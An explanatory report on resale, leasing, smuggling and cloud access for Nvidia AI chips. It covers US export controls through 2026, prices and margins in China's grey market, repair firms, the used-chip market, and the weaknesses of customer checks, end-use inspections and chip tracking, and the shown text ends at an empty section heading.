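# Secondary and grey markets for AI chips and the limits of compute oversight

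## How AI chips are sold, resold and rented, and what oversight assumes

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, of Santa Clara in California, designs the best known of them, including the H100, the H200 and the newer B200 and B300. The secondary market for these chips takes in all trade after their first sale to a user, lawful or not. Some of it is grey-market trade, meaning trade outside the channels that the maker authorises, and this may be entirely legal in the country where it takes place. Some of it is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the strongest AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI, a research group, has counted allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.)

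Governments are interested in computing power, or "compute", because it is easier to control than anything else that goes into an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. A leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so a big project is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Very few firms can make them. The manufacturing equipment is among the most sophisticated in the world, and the special memory the chips need is in short supply, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

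Concentration helps oversight only until the chips are first sold, though. A few firms make the chips but many own them, and a supplier cannot refuse the buyers its customers resell to. Sastry and colleagues themselves list diversion and evasion among the things that could undermine controls on compute.

### From Nvidia to a user

An H200 AI chip can pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip and contract manufacturers in Asia make it. Nvidia then sells it to a server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell, which mounts it in a server, typically with seven others. A distributor buys the server and sells it to a cloud company, which owns or leases AI chips and rents out their computing power. The cloud company installs the server in a data centre, quite possibly in a building somebody else owns, and an AI developer in another country rents it over the internet.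 Many chains are shorter. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) counts server makers, distributors, large cloud companies and AI developers among its direct customers, and calls those who buy through them indirect customers.

The chip and the server each carry a serial number, so an investigator with the machine in hand and the makers' sales files can usually work out who bought it first. Ownership gets harder to trace with each sale, because each firm in the chain may know only whom it bought from and whom it sold to. Nvidia's invoice names the server maker, and the server maker's invoice names the distributor. The cloud company appears in Nvidia's files only if someone passes its name back up the chain. If the cloud company later sells the server second-hand, the only record may be a private contract between the two parties. One measure Sastry and colleagues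 discuss, an international registry of AI chips, would bring these records together.

Location is worse, partly because "where a chip was sold" has several meanings, which can produce very different figures. For the quarter that ended in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's sales by billing address as $10.1 billion to Singapore and $2.8 billion to China. Nvidia has since recast the same quarter by the headquarters of its direct customers. China, including Hong Kong, now accounts for $4.0 billion, and all countries other than China, Taiwan and the United States account for less than $1 billion combined. Most of the sales billed to Singapore are therefore now counted under those three places, although no chips moved.

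Neither set of figures shows where the chips went. Nvidia said in 2025 that goods billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that US-based customers accounted for 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there. It gives a similar warning about the headquarters figures. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* set the growth in sales to Singapore, a city with few end users, beside an account of smuggling routes, but a billing address is weak evidence of diversion, or of its absence. The same problem arises on a larger scale with Taiwan. Customers with headquarters there bought $27 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to July 2026, out of $96 billion in all. By Nvidia's own estimate, 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from such customers in the previous fiscal year came ultimately from end customers in the United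 States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for everywhere else.

The user is the hardest to identify from outside, because the user can change while the chip stays in its rack. Nvidia's recent contracts with cloud companies are an ordinary, lawful example. The cloud companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity back from them, typically for six years. The cloud companies may stop serving Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone who pays more. Nvidia's commitments under these contracts stood at $36 billion in July 2026. A change of tenant involves no shipment or customs form, so the cloud company's account records may be the only evidence of it. If the tenant is another cloud company that rents the capacity out again, those records show only that company's name, not its customers.

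### US export rules from October 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced controls on advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, with China as the main target. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips in these versions from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

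BIS closed that gap in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. It began judging chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Slowing the link between chips does not change their TPP. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

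Other changes in the same rule bear more directly on resale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the licence requirement to further groups of countries, although it would presume approval for most buyers there. It treated a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, as a restricted buyer wherever it took delivery. It also added five "red flags", warning signs that should prompt a seller to ask more questions before shipping. In January 2025 BIS went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. The new administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

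By then Nvidia had another chip for China, the H20, designed to fall below the 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The licence requirement stayed in place, although accounts often say that the government lifted it in July, when Nvidia announced that it had assurances of licences. The government granted licences in August, on terms that gave it 15 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 under those licences, compared with $4.6 billion in the ten weeks or so before the requirement took effect.

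In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government, which ABC News put at 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examined the arrangement's legal basis. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial, under which applicants should expect a refusal, with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of each shipment. The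 recipient must screen remote users, and the applicant must list those from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The easing of H200 controls covers only exports from the United States to users located in China. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports to China from third countries, transfers within China, and purchases by companies with a Chinese parent for sites abroad. Every route through the secondary market therefore stayed as restricted as before. Direct exports have been small. The Chinese government restricted purchases, and H200 shipments under the programme made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

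### Four channels after the first sale

In the simplest channel, resale, an owner sells a chip, or the server containing it, to somebody else. This is lawful in most countries, provided the chip does not go to a destination or buyer that export rules restrict. In China, even restricted Nvidia chips can be legally received and sold, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. US rules, however, cover transfers within a country as well as exports to it, so a sale between two Chinese companies can need a US licence, which BIS would review with a presumption of denial. But American officials cannot raid a warehouse in China, and the Chinese authorities have no law of their own to enforce against the seller, so a dealer can openly advertise chips whose sale breaches US export controls.

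The owner of a leased chip keeps title to it but gives another party possession for a fixed period. US restrictions on destination and end user apply to leased chips much as they do to sold ones, so a lease is lawful wherever the equivalent sale would be. Leasing complicates inspection because the owner's name no longer identifies who holds the chip.

Smuggling means moving chips across a border in breach of export controls. US law has always forbidden it, though the chips covered by the rules have changed. According to The Economist, smugglers usually send chips through several countries and front companies, which buy in their own names for a hidden buyer. They also falsify export papers or mislabel boxes to get the chips past customs. The first leg may look legitimate, because Singapore and Malaysia, for instance, came under a specific licence requirement only in November 2026. Diversion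 is a broader term that covers any movement of chips away from the buyer, place or use declared at sale, even within the same city.

Cloud reselling leaves the chips where they are. A company rents out their computing power over a network, often after renting it from another cloud company, and the customer never takes possession of the chips. For most of the period this was the widest lawful route to computing power for Chinese AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore serve a customer in China to whom the chips could not lawfully be shipped. That route narrowed when BIS announced a licence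 requirement for large-scale remote access in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes BIS's current claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements as contestable.

### Three checks and what they take for granted

Export controls on chips depend on someone being able to confirm how buyers use the chips after the sale, detect when chips are diverted through third countries, and keep restricted customers off cloud services. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Governments hope to get them from know-your-customer rules, end-use checks and chip tracking.

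Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a seller or cloud company to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer, and what the customer plans to do with the chips. This approach assumes that the company on the order form is the real buyer, and that a purpose stated at signing will still hold a year later. It also relies on each seller knowing enough about the customer's overall activity. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud company can split its work among several others or move to another jurisdiction.

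US law requires less of sellers than the phrase "know your customer" might suggest. Sellers must make inquiries when they see red flags, but their liability generally depends on what they knew. The Congressional Research Service observes that this "knowledge" standard limits how far firms are responsible for the end use of their exports. A seller who makes inquiries, receives plausible documents and ships the chips may well not be liable. The January 2026 rule also relies on the recipient in China to screen remote users of the chips, even though the recipient is itself under scrutiny.

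An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the export documents. Inspectors need an accurate address, the host government's permission to enter, and a way to tell whether the machines they see are the ones the exporter shipped. BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even a successful check provides evidence only about the day of the visit. It also reveals little about who is using the servers, since a customer can rent them from another continent without leaving any visible sign in the data centre.

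Chip tracking covers any means of following a chip after it leaves the seller. Some methods are administrative, such as requiring owners to report each transfer to a registry of serial numbers. Others are technical, such as location verification, which confirms roughly where a chip is. A registry depends on honest reporting, which owners with something to hide have little reason to provide. Location verification relies less on the owner's word and more on hardware and software that the owner cannot fool or switch off. It also assumes that a chip's location is a good indication of who benefits from it. That is reasonable for a smuggled server, but a rented server can stay at the location declared in its export papers while a customer in China uses it remotely.

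## The open resale market in China

Dealers in mainland China can sell restricted chips openly and want customers to find them, so reporters have seen more of this part of the trade than of any other. They have done this by visiting shops, answering advertisements and asking to see contracts.

The resale market started small. The Japan Times (2023) described vendors in SEG Plaza, a skyscraper in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district, who did not advertise A100s but could supply a few to customers who asked discreetly. A year later, sellers were advertising online and some orders ran to hundreds of chips.

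### Counting the sellers

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 chip distributors on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many sold dozens of chips a month. In August The New York Times (2024) reported an active trade in restricted Nvidia chips. It found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them and spoke to 11. Several traders said that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. One showed evidence that more than 2,000 chips worth $103 million were shipped from Hong Kong to the mainland in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Nvidia and other American companies said they follow the export rules but cannot control their whole distribution chain, and The New York Times found no evidence that the chips came directly from Nvidia.

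The Times's research partner C4ADS (2024), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also identified 12 state-affiliated entities in China that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began. C4ADS (2026) later found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. These quantities are tiny, but the findings identify buyers, which shop visits rarely do.

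Seller counts are weaker evidence than they look. The Journal's 70 distributors and the Times' 100 shops probably overlap, and the reporters spoke to at most 36 sellers in total. A shop that offers a chip may also still have to find one. 华尔街见闻's *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 article by the Chinese magazine Caijing about people trying to resell B300s, describes a broker who went to a Shenzhen hotel that August after hearing that an owner of B300 servers was staying there. The broker found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting, so dozens of sellers can evidently offer the same server.

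Online listings have the same problem. For the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, ran automated searches of two Chinese shopping sites and a forum, then checked each result by hand. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, which would imply a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, while the largest sales probably never appear online, so the error could go either way. (Seller counts feed into the statistical estimates of total smuggling, which inherit these doubts.)

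The Financial Times used better evidence in July 2025. It concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals that at least $1 billion of restricted chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) notes that the total was an estimate based on the contracts the newspaper had reviewed. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces sold B200s, H100s and H200s, some of them to companies that equip data centres for Chinese AI developers. According to Business Today's *Over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China* (2025), one Shanghai distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of B200 systems at up to $500,000 a rack, which would be about 800 racks at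 that top price.

Reuters could not verify the findings (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Still, contracts that list quantities and prices are much stronger evidence of trade than a shopkeeper's claim to have stock. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products makes no technical or financial sense, because it supports only authorised products. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* quotes the finding that there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the trade or knew about it.

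A month later Gamers Nexus, an outlet that reviews computer hardware, released a long video investigation, later published in writing as *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Its team travelled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Taipei, among other places, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews, with each person leading them to at least one more. They met middlemen, users and repairers, as well as a man in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the processors to Chinese companies in breach of US law. Several people in Asia answered the same question with the idiom "open one eye, close one eye", meaning to look away. Following introductions in this way is good for learning how the trade works, but it doesn't show how big the trade is.

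### How a sale goes through, or fails

Brokers put buyers in touch with owners for a fee, and many never handle a chip. The Caijing article describes one attempted sale in September 2026. A broker, his client and the owner's side visited three warehouses in Hong Kong, where the broker counted at least four B300s, eight H100s and more than ten H200s. The client, a Shenzhen company, chose four servers with AMD's MI350X, which US rules also restrict, and took two away. The client was to pay yuan to a company owned by the broker's friends, who would pay the owner in US dollars and bring the servers over the border to Shenzhen.

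The parties first argued about tax, because ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong are subject to 13 per cent value-added tax and the seller would bear only 10. Then the friends' company, whose account was usually dormant, could not complete the foreign currency transfer. A mainland trading company finally took over the payment, customs declaration and transport and kept a share, while the broker earned nothing.

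The tax dispute shows that at least some restricted servers enter China through an ordinary customs declaration. Another broker in the article looked for stock by searching public customs and tax records for trading companies that had suddenly paid a lot of tax on technology imports. An outside investigator could presumably try the same search.

Buyers have little protection if a seller backs out. The price in a contract of 8 September 2026 for B300 servers in Shenzhen was 10.3 million yuan each, tax included, with delivery within four to eight weeks. The seller would owe 5 per cent of the contract's value for late delivery, or 30 per cent plus a refund if it sold the goods to someone else. With prices rising so fast, these penalties were too small to deter sellers. If a seller had agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and the market price reached 13 million by the time it arrived,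 the seller could refund the buyer, pay a penalty of 2.1 million, sell the server elsewhere and still make 3.9 million more than by honouring the contract. One broker claimed that the B300s available for immediate sale had all come from broken contracts of this kind.

Suing might not help, since a court may decline to protect a contract for goods of unlawful origin. Caijing also warns that brokers, financiers and hauliers who handle smuggled servers could be prosecuted in China as accomplices. Some steps in importing restricted chips may therefore be illegal there, even though the chips are sold openly.

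### Prices from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 buyers in Shenzhen paid about twice the usual price for an A100. Pan and Deng, in *Tech war*, found a vendor asking a little less than that, $17,709 for a chip with a suggested retail price of about $10,000. By 2024 the premium had shrunk. Grunewald and Fist reviewed press reports of that year's sales and found that smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought lawfully in the United States and could be delivered in weeks. A Financial Times report, described in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, found that renting access to banned Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States.

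The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 cut Chinese companies off from the best Nvidia chip they could lawfully import, and within weeks distributors were selling B200s. By July a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. Washington signalled that month that H20 sales could resume, and demand for grey-market chips then seems to have fallen, according to Epoch AI. Epoch could not establish whether that demand recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) cites two sources who said Nvidia was telling suppliers in September 2025 that H20 demand remained strong, although the company had not yet begun shipping under its new licences.

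As late as the end of 2025, a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's newest chip at the time, cost less than 20% more in China than in the United States. If the Chinese price included value-added tax, the tax made up most of the difference.

Prices rose sharply in 2026. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported in April that the price of a B300 server had nearly doubled. Their four industry sources attributed this to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, with supplies drying up after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March. By June, the price of the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, had doubled in six months, according to Financial Times reporting cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The newspaper also found that the price of servers with the five-year-old A100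 had roughly tripled, to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Buyers were evidently short of usable chips of every age.

Beijing contributed to this shortage. Washington had approved sales of the H200, but Chinese customs held them up and some companies turned to the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reported a first delivery under tight terms in September. Two months later, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Part of the premium on smuggled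 chips therefore came from China's own import policy.

Prices rose most steeply in the autumn. The spot price of a B300 server passed 15 million yuan in September and 17 million on 10 October. Buyers willing to wait a month or two could sign for about a third less, but risked a broken contract. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million. The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, and a week later *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million. A newspaper account of the Huaqiangbei market published the same day, *在深圳華強北市場 報價比美國高五倍* (星島日報, 2026), reported prices five to seven times those in the United States and added that a similar server had cost $2 million two months earlier.

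| Date | Product | Asking price in China | Price outside China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 chip | $20,000 | about $10,000 | 2 | The Japan Times |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | about $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan (about $1.0 million) | about $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | DGX B300 server | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | about $400,000 | 2.8 | TechSpot |
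| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | over 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) | about $550,000 | 4.5 | 华尔街见闻 |
| 26 November 2026 | B300 server | up to $3.4 million | not stated | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

The ratios are rough. Reports disagree about the American price, and using $550,000 instead of $400,000 lowers the June ratio from 2.8 to 2. The Chinese prices are also mostly asking prices, and many deals fall through.

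Outside China the November rule had the opposite effect. Sellers began offering thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), even though the same model was selling in China for five times its American price. One vendor in Shenzhen said that he sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians as well as to Chinese buyers.

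### What a smuggler earns

Figures for both purchase and resale are available for two deals. The first is the shipment of about 2,000 chips that the New York Times reported. Epoch AI lists it at about $50 million before the mark-up and $103 million at resale, or about $25,000 and $51,500 a chip. The mark-up was therefore about $26,500 a chip, or 106 per cent. In the second deal, a smuggler bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, or $37,500 and about $47,900 a chip. That mark-up was about $10,400 a chip, or 28 per cent.

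The two selling prices are close to each other and to the $50,000 per chip in a third deal, an order of about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Almost all of the difference in mark-up comes from the purchase prices, and the first deal's purchase price is less certain. Epoch AI gives it as a round figure in a column of manufacturers' prices, so it may be an estimate of what the chips would normally cost rather than what the smuggler paid. If those chips had cost $37,500 each, like the others, the mark-up would have been $14,000. The real mark-up per chip on such deals in 2024 may well have been closer to $10,000 than to $26,500.

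These are gross margins, from which the seller has to pay for front companies, transport, storage, brokers and any shipments that officials seize. The same calculation for a B300 server at the October 2026 price gives a gap of almost $2 million between the American and Shenzhen prices, or about $240,000 a chip. Several companies share that sum, and small brokers seem to get very little of it. One small broker in the Caijing article expected a fee of about $5,000 a server and had not closed a sale in two months. Most of the profit goes to transit companies outside mainland China that can obtain the servers.

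### What the premium says about supply

A buyer who pays five times the official price cannot easily get the chip another way and expects to earn a great deal from using it. The premium also covers the seller's risk of losing the goods or going to prison. It rises when smuggling becomes harder or demand grows, and both happened in 2026. Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the increase to the crackdown and to Chinese technology companies scrambling for hardware to run their models. Caijing also found speculators, including restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners, trying to broker B300s.

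The premium therefore doesn't measure how many chips get through. A price can double because supply has halved or because demand has doubled, and it can double even while supply grows if demand grows faster. The Financial Times documented more than $1 billion of sales in three months of 2025, and at the end of that year B300 servers sold for little more than they did in America. When prices were highest, in late 2026, brokers were struggling to find a single server. A small premium is not reassuring, because it can mean that smugglers are able to get plenty of chips, as it probably did in 2024.

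Enforcement and import barriers appear to have made each smuggled server much more expensive in 2026, but prices cannot establish whether they also reduced the total number smuggled.

### Repairs without the maker

In most countries, Nvidia usually replaces faulty chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It cannot lawfully repair or replace restricted products in China, so a repair trade has grown up there. About a dozen small firms were doing this work by July 2025, according to two of them interviewed for BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). They mostly repaired H100s and A100s.

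The owners of one Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before they took up AI chips in late 2024. They now fix up to 500 AI chips a month and have a test room that can hold 256 servers and simulate a customer's data centre. A second firm, which used to rent out chips, can handle up to 200 a month. Repairers test software, replace fans, trace faults in circuit boards and memory, and swap broken parts. The repairers whom Gamers Nexus met also salvage working components from dead boards and rebuild cards by hand, sometimes with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. If they move a processor to another board, the serial number on the old board can no longer be used to trace it.

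Repairs cost much less than the chips. The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), which is 3 to 6 per cent of the roughly $50,000 that smuggled H100s fetched in 2024. The second charges about a tenth of the chip's original price. The existence of these firms suggests that restricted products can be used without Nvidia's support, at least for the older chips, although Nvidia calls this "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". There is less evidence about the B300, and Nvidia argues that large, complex systems are harder to run without the maker's help.

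The repair trade, sometimes cited as proof of large-scale smuggling, is decent evidence of it for the H100, because the United States banned sales of that chip to China before its launch. A100 repairs are poor evidence, since Nvidia sold the A100 in China for more than two years before the ban.

### Why buyers accept the risk

Chinese alternatives were much weaker, at least in mid-2025. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip was two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one, and about seven times as powerful for training as the best chip American companies could lawfully export to China. Most developers have also built their systems around Nvidia's software. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. The H20 was not an obvious substitute either, because Nvidia designed it for running finished models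 and industry sources expected a server with eight of them to cost more than 1 million yuan.

A grey-market server can also pay for itself. In April 2026, a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month in China on a one-year contract. At that rate, an owner who paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about 37 months, before electricity and other costs, compared with about 20 months at the American price. A heavily used Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so the investment is risky but defensible if rents hold up.

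Renting also keeps the hardware off the balance sheets of the companies that use it. Many large Chinese technology companies avoid owning restricted Nvidia hardware because they fear American sanctions, according to Pan and colleagues. A group of investors told Caijing that it had built a data centre in Guizhou province with about 512 H200 machines, 128 H100s and 64 B300s, and had rented all of it to a single large internet company.

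## Lawful trade in used and leased chips

Outside China, selling a used AI chip is usually legal. Data centres sell equipment they have replaced, and companies that ordered too much sell unopened stock. Most of this trade is harmless, but it matters for oversight because every resale passes the chip to an owner whom the first seller never checked.

### Where used chips come from

Owners usually sell AI chips because faster ones have come out. Standard Mobile Company, in *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), estimates that large operators now replace AI chips in under three years instead of five, and that the chips displaced in 2025 and 2026 are worth $4.2 billion second-hand. Standard Mobile is a reseller, so it has an interest in overstating supply. But in early 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis found, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates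 they had signed two or three years earlier, in some cases through 2028. A chip under contract until 2028 is unlikely to leave its rack before then, so the shortage has probably delayed sales of used H100s. More should come up for sale as those contracts end.

Some chips sold as used have never been switched on. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market study by a firm that values collateral for lenders, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, reached the second-hand market in volume in early 2026. Most came from cancelled orders and short leases that had passed to someone else.

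Disposal firms and refurbishers buy retired machines in bulk, test them and resell them with a limited warranty. Others sell directly online. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed 9,600 A100s in 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Compute Exchange, a marketplace that had previously dealt only in rented capacity, began matching buyers and sellers of used H100s and A100s in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Hobbyists also sell single cards on forums. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cites a Reddit seller who offered three unused H100s for $18,000 each.

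### Prices, rents and useful life

No public exchange records completed sales, so each price series measures something different. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduces the median asking price that vendors post for eight-chip servers. Barkr combines public listings with its own transaction records. Compute Exchange bases its ranges on supplier quotes and broker data. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, from the disposal firm HOBI, gives ranges with little method behind them, as does Standard Mobile.

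SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month about rents on one-year contracts, which cover far more of the market than hourly rentals do. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions with a sample of advertised rates.

| What the figure measures | Amount per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|
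| Used A100, resale price, April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 | Standard Mobile Company |
| Used A100 with 80 GB of memory, quotes and broker data, third quarter of 2026 | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange, in IntuitionLabs |
| Used A100, listings and transactions, April 2026 | $10,000–15,000 | Barkr |
| Retired H100, resale value | $15,000–20,000 | HOBI |
| Used H100 (SXM5 version), quotes and broker data, third quarter of 2026 | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange, in IntuitionLabs |
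| Used H100, listings and transactions, April 2026 | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr |
| Refurbished H100 in an eight-chip server, median asking price | $30,750 | Hashrate Index |
| H100 rent, one-year contracts, March 2026 | $2.35 an hour | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 rent, transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 an hour | EconoTimes |
| H100 rent, median of 36 advertised rates, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 an hour | EconoTimes |
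| A100 rent, on demand from one provider (RunPod), September 2026 | $1.59 an hour | IntuitionLabs |

The highest A100 figure is more than five times the lowest, partly because the figures cover different products. The A100 comes with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and one version fits only a special server board that few small buyers own. The eBay cluster works out at about $6,200 a chip, including the servers. Barkr's range looks high by comparison, but Barkr guarantees its valuations to lenders, so it has a reason not to overstate them. The H100 estimates are closer together.

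Rents and resale prices can move in opposite directions. In March 2026, Barkr's resale index was at a record high, 18 per cent above July 2024, while hourly H100 rents were 60 to 70 per cent below their early 2024 peak of almost $8. Barkr called the fall in rents structural, but by then one-year contracts had risen from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35. A separate index from the data firm Silicon Data, cited by IntuitionLabs, reached $2.82 in October 2026, up from $2.37 at its launch in May 2025.

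Companies also disagree about how long the equipment lasts. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025. These are accounting assumptions about servers and network equipment in general and don't predict when a particular chip will fail or what it will sell for. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year for data-centre chips. At that rate, a little over half would run for six years without a failure, and owners can have many of the others repaired. Barkr estimates that Microsoft kept its V100s, the generation before the A100, in commercial service for about seven and a half years.

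### From the first owner to the third

Suppose a cloud company bought an H100 in mid-2024 for $35,000, within the retail range of $25,000 to $40,000 in Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Rented out around the clock at $2.35 an hour, the chip would bring in about $20,600 a year before electricity, staff and other costs. In autumn 2026 the company sells it for $17,500, the middle of HOBI's range, to a disposal firm, which tests it and sells it to a small AI developer for $24,500, the middle of Compute Exchange's range. The developer, the chip's third owner, has paid 70 per cent of the original price. The disposal firm's $7,000 margin is only illustrative, because the two resale prices come from different sources. If the H100's price falls as the A100's has, a fourth owner might pay less than $10,000 for it around 2028.

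The disposal firm is the only company that handled this chip earlier and knows about the developer. It may never hear of a fourth owner, because refurbishers' warranties often end with the first resale, which leaves later buyers little reason to contact the refurbisher. ServerMonkey and Alta Technologies, two refurbishers whose terms IntuitionLabs examined, do not transfer their warranties.

Nvidia acknowledged the problem in December 2025, after American prosecutors announced a smuggling case. Axios' *DOJ*, a news report on that case, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that "millions of controlled GPUs are in service at businesses, homes, and schools" and that the company would work with the government and customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling". The mention of homes suggests that the figure includes powerful gaming cards, some of which US rules also restrict, and not only data-centre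 chips. The spokesperson also described reviews of second-hand sales as strict, but it is hard to see how any review by Nvidia would reach a private sale on eBay.

### Leases, loans and failed borrowers

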